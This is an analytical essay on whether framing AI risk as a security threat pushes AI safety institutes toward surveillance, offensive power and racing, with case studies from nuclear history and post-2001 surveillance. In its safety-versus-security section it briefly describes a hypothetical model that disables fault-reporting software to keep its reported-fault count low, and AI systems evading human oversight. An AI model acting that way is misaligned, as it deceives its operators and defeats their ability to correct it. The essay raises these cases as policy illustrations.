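# How threat framing drives capability buildup in AI safety institutions

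## Safety, security and the question of capability buildup

Threat framing means describing a risk mainly as something an adversary may do to us, and therefore as a matter for security agencies. In AI policy, the adversaries are usually criminals, terrorists or rival states. Critics suspect that if officials describe the dangers of AI as the work of enemies, the public bodies meant to reduce those dangers will drift toward surveillance, secrecy and building more powerful technology. These bodies would then do less about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

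The claim is that threat framing causes capability buildup through a series of steps. Officials, companies or campaigners frame a risk as a threat. A government responds with a security mandate, which instructs an agency to protect the country against an adversary. The agency then receives money, staff and tools. Later the threat fades or changes, but the agency keeps the tools and finds other uses for them, and in the meantime alignment work has lost out on money and staff. If any step fails, the later ones don't follow, and each step needs its own evidence.

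Political scientists call it securitisation when an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for this process in twenty-five US texts by government bodies, technical organisations and newspapers. They separate threat language, which names an enemy and justifies measures such as secrecy, from risk language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions. In their counts, the theme of adversaries overlapped with militarisation 18 times and with regulation once, while the theme of risk overlapped with militarisation 27 times and with regulation 66 times. These counts measure vocabulary and don't show whether budgets change with it.

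In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, an essay from early 2025, Leicht worries that the tools will persist. Leicht calls securitisation irreversible because once information is secret and "the Pentagon has another budget item to cling onto", nobody can easily undo the arrangement. This is a prediction, and the same essay gives reason to doubt that the earlier links are inevitable, since the internet and consumer electronics had enormous strategic value and stayed mostly in civilian hands.

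Much of the direct evidence comes from two institutions, one in the US and one in the UK. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is now part of the Cabinet Office. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who study both AI misuse and alignment.

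### Harm with and without an adversary

A change from "safety" to "security" matters only if the words mean different things. In broad usage, safety means preventing harm from any cause, and security means preventing harm by an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" more narrowly, for preventing unintended harm only. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m*. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the text with a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives, and a mismatch shows that it was corrupted. An eavesdropper, Eve, can easily defeat this check by writing a false message and attaching the matching checksum. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which only a holder of the secret key *k* can compute.

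The keyed code detects both Eve's tampering and accidental noise, but if Alice writes the wrong message, it still arrives with a valid code. Misalignment is closer to Alice's mistake than to noise on the line, so AI security can't be expected to provide safety as well, in the way that the keyed code also protects against noise.

Suppose a company sells a model that writes software, finds flaws in other people's software and can work for a day without supervision. A criminal gang subscribes and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. This is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, and it can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. The hospital can patch its systems.

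A rival state's intelligence service could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It could then run the model on its own machines, where the company cannot monitor it. The defences against theft are ordinary security measures such as encryption, strict limits on access, staff vetting and guarded data centres.

An AI model can also cause harm when the customer is honest. Suppose a hospital uses a model to keep its computers running. The model was rewarded in training for a low count of reported faults, so it switches off the software that reports them. There is no attacker, so locks and background checks would not have helped. The hospital needs alignment research to produce a model with better aims, tests that expose such behaviour before release, and oversight that lets a person step in. When an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot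 stop it, the resulting harm is called loss of control.

Within days of the British institute's change of name, the Center for AI Policy objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that attending only to misuse is like worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring the safety of the airplane. The objection is sound, but it assumes that the institute would attend only to misuse, as its new name suggested.

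Actual cases also mix the categories. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause a crash, and a model with badly specified aims is easier to manipulate. Lin and colleagues also describe a conflict, in which openness about how a model works helps researchers debug it but also helps attackers find its weak points. This suggests that alignment work could suffer even without any shift in funding, because an agency that keeps its findings from enemies also keeps them from outside alignment researchers.

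Threat framing can also cast the AI system itself as the adversary. In October 2026 the British government said it would explore stronger provisions in a cyber security bill and the rules around it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes among the risks loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) likewise has a section on AI as a source of threat, which uses the terms capability, intent and control. Analysts have long applied the first two terms to hostile states.

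Alignment research can also adopt the language of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants for alignment grants two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Work on prevention treats the system as a possible threat, while work on design is alignment in the strict sense. Threat framing can therefore cover misaligned AI, though it may still favour containing such systems over finding out why they misbehave. This is a narrower worry than the usual complaint that threat framing leaves out alignment.

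### Three kinds of capability buildup

Capability buildup is growth in an institution's ability to conduct surveillance, carry out attacks or build more powerful AI, as distinct from its ability to make AI safe.

Surveillance is the power to watch people and what they do with machines, for example through records of what customers ask a chatbot or registers of who owns advanced chips. Monitoring a model's own behaviour uses similar techniques, but it counts as safety work when its purpose is to catch misalignment.

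Offensive power is the ability to break into, disable or destroy what belongs to someone else. In computing, it draws on many of the same skills as defence, because attackers and defenders must both find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. The Cabinet Office reported that two pilots using frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. That work was defensive, but the same skill could be used against a foreign network. Some safety proposals openly rely on offensive power. As Leicht describes it, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers restrain the development of destabilising AI by threatening each other with sabotage.

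Another form of capability buildup is developing stronger AI before a rival does. The White House says in *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Its flagship programme, the Genesis Mission, joins 15 federal agencies with industry and the national laboratories. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race has helped AI companies and safety organisations speed up military uses of AI while lowering safety thresholds. But the White House promises economic rewards as well as security, so threat framing only partly explains the race.

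Growth of any of these kinds does not prove that something has gone wrong, since a country under attack needs well-equipped defenders. The claim is also that the power exceeds what the danger warrants, and that alignment suffers as a result.

### Rival explanations

If an institute changes its name and does more work on misuse and less on alignment, the new framing may have caused the shift. Some other pressure may equally have caused both, and there are four serious candidates.

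The simplest explanation for capability buildup is that the threat is real. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 57 percent expected AI to tilt the near-term balance toward attackers. Neither is a clean measure of the threat, because Burnham's comparison depends on what counts as AI-assisted and the survey polled people who work on threats for a living. But if attacks are multiplying, a rational government would spend more on security however it framed the threat.

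Separating the two explanations requires cases in which the harm is similar but the framing differs. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* offers one such case, arguing that white nationalist terrorism in the United States never provoked the surveillance and policing that Islamic terrorism did. A proper test would compare budgets with the number of attacks and deaths. The threat explains the spending if it rises and falls with the harm, and framing explains it if it follows the label instead.

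Alternatively, politicians may want less regulation and be using "security" as a respectable name for a smaller remit. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety regulation, as Axios reported in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. The US centre is housed in NIST, the standards agency, whose *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" as part of the centre's mission. Deregulation and threat framing both predict less alignment work, but only threat framing predicts more money for the security side of the same body, since a deregulating government has no reason to increase that funding. The US centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's,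 which looks more like neglect than buildup, though the buildup could be taking place in other agencies.

Commercial interest could also come before threat framing and drive it. According to Leicht, defence contractors want long-term government business, and leading AI developers would gain a position that newcomers could hardly challenge. Safety advocates, for their part, want a message that a Republican administration will listen to. If threat language is a way to sell something, the beneficiaries should be using it before officials do, and it should be weak where there is nothing to sell.

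The last rival explanation, which may be the most underrated, is that misuse is easier to test than alignment. An evaluator can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, or measure how much further a novice gets with the model's help. But a model that behaves well in a test of its aims may behave differently elsewhere. NIST tells the US centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and an official who must show results within a year would choose much the same list without thinking about enemies. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the UK institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), conceded that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems. If ease of testing explains the focus on misuse, misuse should dominate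 even at bodies with "safety" in their names, and alignment's share of the work should grow as methods for measuring it improve.

### What would count against the claim

Security work that began before an institute was renamed cannot be a result of the new name. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, already argued that only governments could run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. In the United States, NIST announced a taskforce on AI and national security, with members from Defense, Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, while the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. This timing counts against the claim that the renamings led to the security work, but less against the claim that threat framing did, since threat language may have been present from the start.

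The most direct counter-evidence would be a security mandate followed by more money for alignment, and Britain comes close to providing it. The UK institute changed its name in February 2025. Its May 2025 research agenda made alignment and control one of three priorities, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. That July it opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million grant programme with public and private backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, so even a government that speaks of a race was asking for alignment research. A year after the name change, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the fund had passed £27 million.

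These sums rule out the claim that a security mandate ends alignment work. Security could still crowd out alignment, however, because alignment's share of funding can shrink even as its budget grows. Part of the new money came from companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It is also unclear how long the programme will last. The institute said on one page that it expected applications to reopen in summer 2026, but on the front page of *The Alignment Project* it said a similar programme that year was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it gave only a single figure, so alignment's share of the larger budget is unknown.

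A mandate that brought no money would be evidence against the link between mandates and funding, and the US centre may be such a case. An agency that gave up a power, or let it lapse, once the danger had passed would be evidence against the idea that tools outlast threats. Neither institute is old enough to test that idea, but counterterrorism offers more than two decades of budgets, court cases and expired laws since 2001.

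## How a claim of threat becomes authority

Politicians call many things threats, but only some of these claims lead a legislature or a president to grant new powers. Securitisation theory is political scientists' main attempt to explain the difference. It is relevant to the first steps of the argument about capability buildup, in which a description of danger leads to a security mandate.

### The parts of a securitisation

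Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitisation theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School, after the city where they worked at a peace research institute. They treat securitisation as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a securitising actor presents an issue as an immediate and existential threat to a referent object (whatever the actor says is in danger), then asks an audience to accept measures that the normal rules of politics would forbid.

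The American case for invading Iraq has all of these parts. In 2002 and early 2003 President George W. Bush, the securitising actor, told Americans that Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction endangered the United States, the referent object. The exceptional measure was a preventive war. Until the audience agreed, Bush had only made a securitising move. Balzacq and colleagues (2015) open their review of the theory by noting that Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that the weapons existed. Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002.

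Many claims of threat do not lead to emergency measures. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat language that presents humanity as what must be protected. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, but governments responded with a summit, voluntary commitments and testing institutes, all of which belong to ordinary politics.

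It isn't always obvious which measures are exceptional. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists what critics associate with securitisation, including stronger executive power, secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights. A bigger budget for a testing body is not on that list. A duty to report on the training of large AI models, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed, is not on it either, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the drug and aviation industries work under similar rules. An AI institute can therefore grow a good deal without securitisation in the strict sense.

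After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles in Iraq. A Copenhagen scholar would describe Bush's success in the same way if the inspectors had found plenty, so critics complain that the theory cannot distinguish a constructed threat from a real one. Wæver accepts this description of the theory. In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, Wæver calls "securityness" a quality "not of threats but of their handling". On this view, danger alone doesn't determine what governments treat as a security matter. *Against Aschenbrenner* illustrates this with a power station near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the power station, but if a missile from the same country killed five people, the neighbour would consider bombing the launch site.

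The illustration proves less than it seems to, because a missile is evidence of hostile intent and more may follow, which gives the neighbour reasons beyond habit or rhetoric to react differently. Some later writers have tried to put the real danger back into the theory. The book chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* makes the duty to securitise independent of what the people in charge believe about the threat. Judging a securitisation by that standard takes evidence from outside the theory, such as the inspectors' findings in Iraq. With AI too, securitisation theory may explain how an agency obtained a power, but only evidence about the danger can show whether the power was excessive.

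### Audiences and routines

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, thought the founders of securitisation theory had said too little about the audience. In work from 2005 onward, he treated securitisation as persuasion, which depends on who is listening, what they already fear and what they have the power to grant. He separated moral support, such as public approval, from formal support, such as a vote in parliament. Bush had both at home for the invasion of Iraq. The UN Security Council never authorised it, but Bush could go ahead because he commanded the American forces and already had the agreement of Congress, which controls the money. The attacks of September 2001 had also made the claim of a threat easier to believe.

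Attention to the audience also helps with a second complaint, that the theory can't be proven wrong. If a researcher infers that the audience accepted a threat because a security law passed, or rejected it because the law failed, no outcome can count against the theory. To avoid this circular reasoning, the researcher has to name the audience in advance and look for signs of acceptance that predate the security measures, such as polls, votes or private papers. The theory's prediction would then fail if the audience accepted a threat claim and no measures followed.

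Researchers have not made enough use of cases where a claim of threat failed. Baele and Jalea (2023), in *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, reviewed 171 papers from 15 journals and described the theory as "at a crossroads". Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that researchers generally neglect unsuccessful securitisations. If scholars mostly study the successes, they can't say how often threat language leads to nothing, which is what one would need to know about AI.

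Didier Bigo, the leading figure of the Paris School, looked for securitisation in the daily work of security officials rather than in speeches. He studied European police, customs and intelligence officers in the 1990s, as their governments opened internal borders. These officers compared files, built shared databases and competed for budgets, and in the process came to treat migration, drug smuggling and terrorism as one connected problem. No leader had to declare an emergency for this to happen. The officers had tools for finding suspicious people, and they defined the problem as one those tools could solve.

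These accounts lead to different expectations about institutions. If the Copenhagen School is right, new powers should follow a public claim of mortal danger, with a visible break from the usual rules. If Balzacq is right, a claim should change little unless it persuades the people who control the law and the money, however much press coverage it gets. On Bigo's account, an agency can build up its capabilities without any dramatic claim, so its recruits, data and partner agencies should predict its work better than its name or its minister's speeches.

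One comparison by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells fits Bigo's account best. They coded passages by theme in Biden's 2023 executive order and in the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president.

| Theme | Commission report (2019) | Biden's order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% of codings | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

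The commission also referred to China 696 times. Congress gave it a national security mandate before it used any threat language, which is the reverse of the usual claim. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider whether the language follows the president, because most of the threat-heavy texts date from Donald Trump's first term. But a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI mostly used the language of risk, and there are too few documents to settle the question. Influence could easily run both ways, with a threat claim leading to the creation of a security body whose staff then make more threat claims.

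### "Situational Awareness" as a securitising move

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, will arrive by about 2027, and that superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, will arrive by 2030. Its political argument, made in the chapters *The Free World Must Prevail*, *IV. The Project* and *V. Parting Thoughts*, matches the Copenhagen scheme in almost every part.

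| Part of the theory | In the essay |
|---|---|
| Securitising actor | Aschenbrenner, who claims to be among "perhaps a few hundred people" who understand what is coming |
| Referent object | The United States and the "free world" |
| Existential threat | The Chinese Communist Party reaching superintelligence first, by building faster or by stealing American models |
| Audience | AI researchers in San Francisco and officials in Washington |
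| Exceptional measures | A government-led AGI project, with extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure facilities and less freedom to leave |

The project would bring every kind of capability buildup. It would monitor its own staff, develop weapons and build the most powerful AI as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner also presents it as a way to help alignment. With a lead of two months over China, the United States would have no margin for safety, but with two years it could pause for six months at a critical point or give a large share of its computing power to alignment research. In his plan, the buildup comes first and alignment benefits later, if the government is willing to give up some of its lead.

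*Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 forum post whose author signs comments as GideonF, is the fullest critique of Aschenbrenner's essay to use securitisation theory. GideonF counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Only 1 of the 7 uses of "existential" clearly concerned the danger that AGI poses to humanity, while 3 concerned an "existential race" with China. GideonF also doubted that a government with a lead would ever slow down. Officials who have come to believe that survival depends on supremacy may find reasons to keep racing even when no rival is close. American officials in the Cold War believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb effort had failed.

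Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", a forecast that the national security state would step in whether anyone liked it or not. GideonF called it performative, meaning that the forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. GideonF's reading has some support in the same chapter, where Aschenbrenner writes that the country will need the government to run the project, and that if the project is inevitable, an earlier start seems better. The commenter jacobjacob, who agreed with much of the forecast, had the impression that Aschenbrenner deliberately wrote it to be self-fulfilling. Another commenter, Joseph Miller, replied that most of the claims being objected to were empirical, and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true.

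Stephen Clare replied that GideonF had treated the matter as a choice between narratives and had left out incentives. Aschenbrenner does consider an international treaty but calls the hope for one "fanciful", because if a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. GideonF admitted missing this passage but answered that Aschenbrenner had not justified the claim, since states that mainly want to be safe might prefer a stable agreement to a race that nobody can be sure of winning. Clare then agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but said critics still had to show that securitisation was more dangerous on balance than attempting cooperation, which might itself spread dangerous technology or entrench authoritarian governments.

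Clare is right that changing the framing would not remove a real incentive to cheat. But the incentive in this case rests on a belief that a lead of months would be decisive in a technology that did not yet exist. Officials in 2024 could not observe whether this was true, so they had to rely on people who claimed to know, such as Aschenbrenner. Their estimate of what winning was worth came from the framing, which makes the framing and the incentive hard to separate.

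The audience accepted the move only partially, at most. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a Washington think tank on technology and national security, noted in January 2025 that the United States still had no explicitly named national AGI programme. By late 2026 the White House spoke openly of a race for superintelligence and ran the Genesis Mission with the AI industry, yet the leading companies remained separate private firms. Even this partial acceptance is hard to credit to one essay, since the National Security Commission had been writing about China in similar terms five years earlier.

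### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

GideonF took the central argument from Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who wrote his doctoral thesis on why states fail to act against dangers to the whole species. Buzan and Wæver had coined the term macrosecuritisation for cases in which the thing said to be under threat is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. There is no world government to act for humanity, so the great powers have to agree. According to the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post, Sears found that consensus becomes possible when leaders see a danger mainly as a threat to humanity. When they see it mainly as a threat to the nation, they fear their rivals more than the danger itself, and each government concentrates on its own power.

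Sears names three influences on which view prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much sway domestic groups have over the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat. The first partly supports Clare, because the distribution of power is not a matter of words. Sears counts a case as "macrosecuritization failure" only if states respond too weakly to neutralise the danger. GideonF infers that national framing is dangerous "definitionally", but evidence that the framing causes the danger has to come from the historical cases, not the definition.

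The best-known example is the plan for international control of atomic energy. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no defence against atomic weapons. They tied the salvation of civilisation to international control (Nuclear Policy 101, 2025). The United Nations then created an Atomic Energy Commission, and in March 1946 an American committee produced a detailed scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report (National Institute for Public Policy, *Struggling with The Bomb*, 2025). The three leaders were speaking for all of humanity, and they had support. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad backing.

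The report's drafters wanted an international Atomic Development Authority. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, they thought a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new dangers. They therefore wanted the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear technology. So a plan to protect humanity also called for capability buildup, though in international hands. The same could happen with AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which governments adopt mass surveillance to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilisation. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) also question whether Sears's programme would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

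The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch had added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The attempt failed and the nuclear arms race followed (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *The Baruch Plan*).

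Much of this fits Sears's argument. The US government put national security first while its diplomats at the talks in New York were still speaking on behalf of humanity. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech. In August Truman signed a law that kept nuclear information secret even from Britain, which had joined the declaration nine months before.

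The Soviet timing fits the thesis poorly, however. Stalin ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, before the declaration and ten months before Baruch spoke. The United States also had a weapon that the Soviet Union lacked. Even a Soviet leader uninterested in security rhetoric would have hesitated to accept a plan that let the United States keep its bombs for the time being. GideonF lists this imbalance among the key reasons for the failure, and suggests that agreement may be easier over superintelligence because nobody has it yet.

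Other scholars explain the failure without making rivalry the main cause. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global dangers, treating them as permanent features of political life, and they find this habit in the atomic debates of the 1940s. Lewis-Jones argues that the routines of nuclear deterrence give states a stable sense of identity, which makes them reluctant to give up the weapons. One case cannot decide between these explanations, but it does show that national framing and the collapse of cooperation occurred together, and that leaders can sincerely present a danger as a threat to humanity and still fail to secure cooperation.

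National security framing can also lead to restraint, as it did with American biological weapons. Richard Nixon ended the country's offensive programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the American decision to national security calculations, since the United States wanted to keep these weapons from spreading to its adversaries. The result was less risk for everybody, though the success was incomplete because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme.

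American officials saw the atomic bomb as a decisive advantage, but they thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might help weaker enemies. This suggests amending Sears's argument to say that a government that thinks in national terms will build up a technology when it expects to gain from having it, and may give it up when it expects others to gain more. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how officials frame the threat and what measures they adopt. *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation*, by contrast, makes the referent object the main test of whether a securitisation is good.

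For AI, the amendment is only mildly reassuring. A government that fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens has a national reason to demand safeguards that also protect other countries, but if it believes Aschenbrenner about decisive advantage, it has a national reason to race. Some officials may believe both. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on defence policy, Mark Beall described a race with China for economic and military supremacy and a second race of "humanity against time", and warned that confusing them "invites catastrophe". He wants the United States to dominate the first without causing disaster in the second. If Sears is right, governments will tend to neglect the second race in favour of the first.

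### One word, three kinds of regulation

Even a successful claim of danger has to pass through existing institutions before it leads to action. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that these institutions determine what the claim becomes. They analysed official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025 in the European Union, the United States and China, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

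Their method turns each set of texts into a network of words. A window fifteen terms wide slides along the text, and the program records which terms appear in it together. Common words meet often by accident, so Guo and Zhang correct for chance with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they appear only together. Guo and Zhang removed links with scores below 0, but kept some links to central terms such as "AI" and "safety" if the pair appeared together often enough. They then measured how many other terms each term was linked to, and how strongly it was linked to other well-connected terms.

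| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | high risk | risk | *anquan* (safety or security) |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan* | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Term tied most strongly to other central terms | conformity assessment | education | generated content |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system to make reliable sector by sector, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. If so, a shared sense of danger doesn't determine what kind of institution a government builds, since it led to product inspection in the EU and content control in China.

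The evidence is too weak for the conclusion, especially for the United States. The finding that Americans understand AI safety as an engineering property rests on two words, "robustness" and "reliability", which each occur once in the American texts as processed. The published counts imply only about 2,000 windows in those texts. "Safety" appears in 280 of them, "robustness" in 15, and the two together in 14, where chance would predict about 2, which produces the score of 0.383. But because the windows overlap, a single occurrence of a word falls in fifteen of them, so all 15 windows with "robustness" contain the same occurrence. The same is true of "reliability", the second-closest neighbour.

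The results for the other two governments are better supported, but they also have simpler explanations. The AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" many times, so "health" would rank high whatever the drafters thought about product safety. Chinese uses the single word *anquan* for both safety and security, so counting words would make the two ideas look fused in almost any Chinese policy text.

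The study is also a poor test of threat framing. Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have already securitised AI, and did not set out to test this. The most connected terms in their American network include "privacy", "bias" and "discrimination", but not "adversary" or "threat". Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts describe an ideal of governance and may not match what officials do.

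## Surveillance technology after the attacks of 2001

The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, left a long record of what officials said and did. The public immediately accepted the claim of an existential threat, and Congress voted for new powers and money. The later steps of the argument about capability buildup still need testing, by asking whether the new tools worked well enough to justify their use and whether anyone withdrew those that didn't.

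Official investigators looked closely at four programmes. Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of records. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected the telephone records of most Americans. State governments set up fusion centres, where local and federal officials share information about possible threats. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, trained officers to spot dangerous people by their behaviour. These four aren't a representative sample of counterterrorism, since investigators tend to examine programmes they suspect have problems.

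### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness began at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Its managers reasoned that people planning an attack must travel, rent rooms, buy materials and move money, and that a computer with enough records could recognise the pattern. The Pentagon told Congress in its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) that it had started the work after the 2001 attacks. By then it had renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness.

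Edward Aldridge, an under secretary of defense, put the system's funding at $10 million for fiscal year 2003. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, calculated $245 million for 2001 to 2003. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because of disagreement over which related projects to count. In its *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003), the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine whether the project was technically feasible. Congress cut off the money before anyone could find out, so the programme's results were never measured.

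### Telephone records

The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk in late 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it collected them under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's applications in secret. The orders relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The records showed the time and length of each call and the numbers at both ends, but not what anyone said.

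An analyst started with a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The computer returned every number in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, and then repeated the step a third time. If each number had 100 contacts that no other number shared, three rounds would reach about a million numbers. The aim was to find a terrorist's unknown associates inside the United States faster than the FBI could through ordinary requests to telephone companies.

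Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism successes to which this programme or another, known as Section 702, had contributed. Only 12 involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined all 12 using classified files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorted them by how the records had helped, with some cases in more than one category.

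| Use of the telephone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects | 7 |
| Sorting urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Learning that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between a Somali number it was tracking and a number in San Diego, and the FBI found that Moalin was using the San Diego number. In 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group, but none of them was charged with planning an attack. Moalin's number had already come up in other FBI investigations, so agents might have found it anyway. The board concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" and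 knew of no threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the investigation.

In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower scheme in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. The board reported in 2020 that the new scheme had cost about $100 million over four years and had led to 15 intelligence reports. The FBI learned something new from two of these reports and opened an investigation because of one of them.

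### Fusion centres and behaviour detection

Federal grants helped states set up fusion centres from 2003. The centres were supposed to pass national intelligence to local police and analyse suspicious activity that the police reported. The Department of Homeland Security could not say how much it had spent on them. According to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*, government estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion over about a decade, excluding state and local money.

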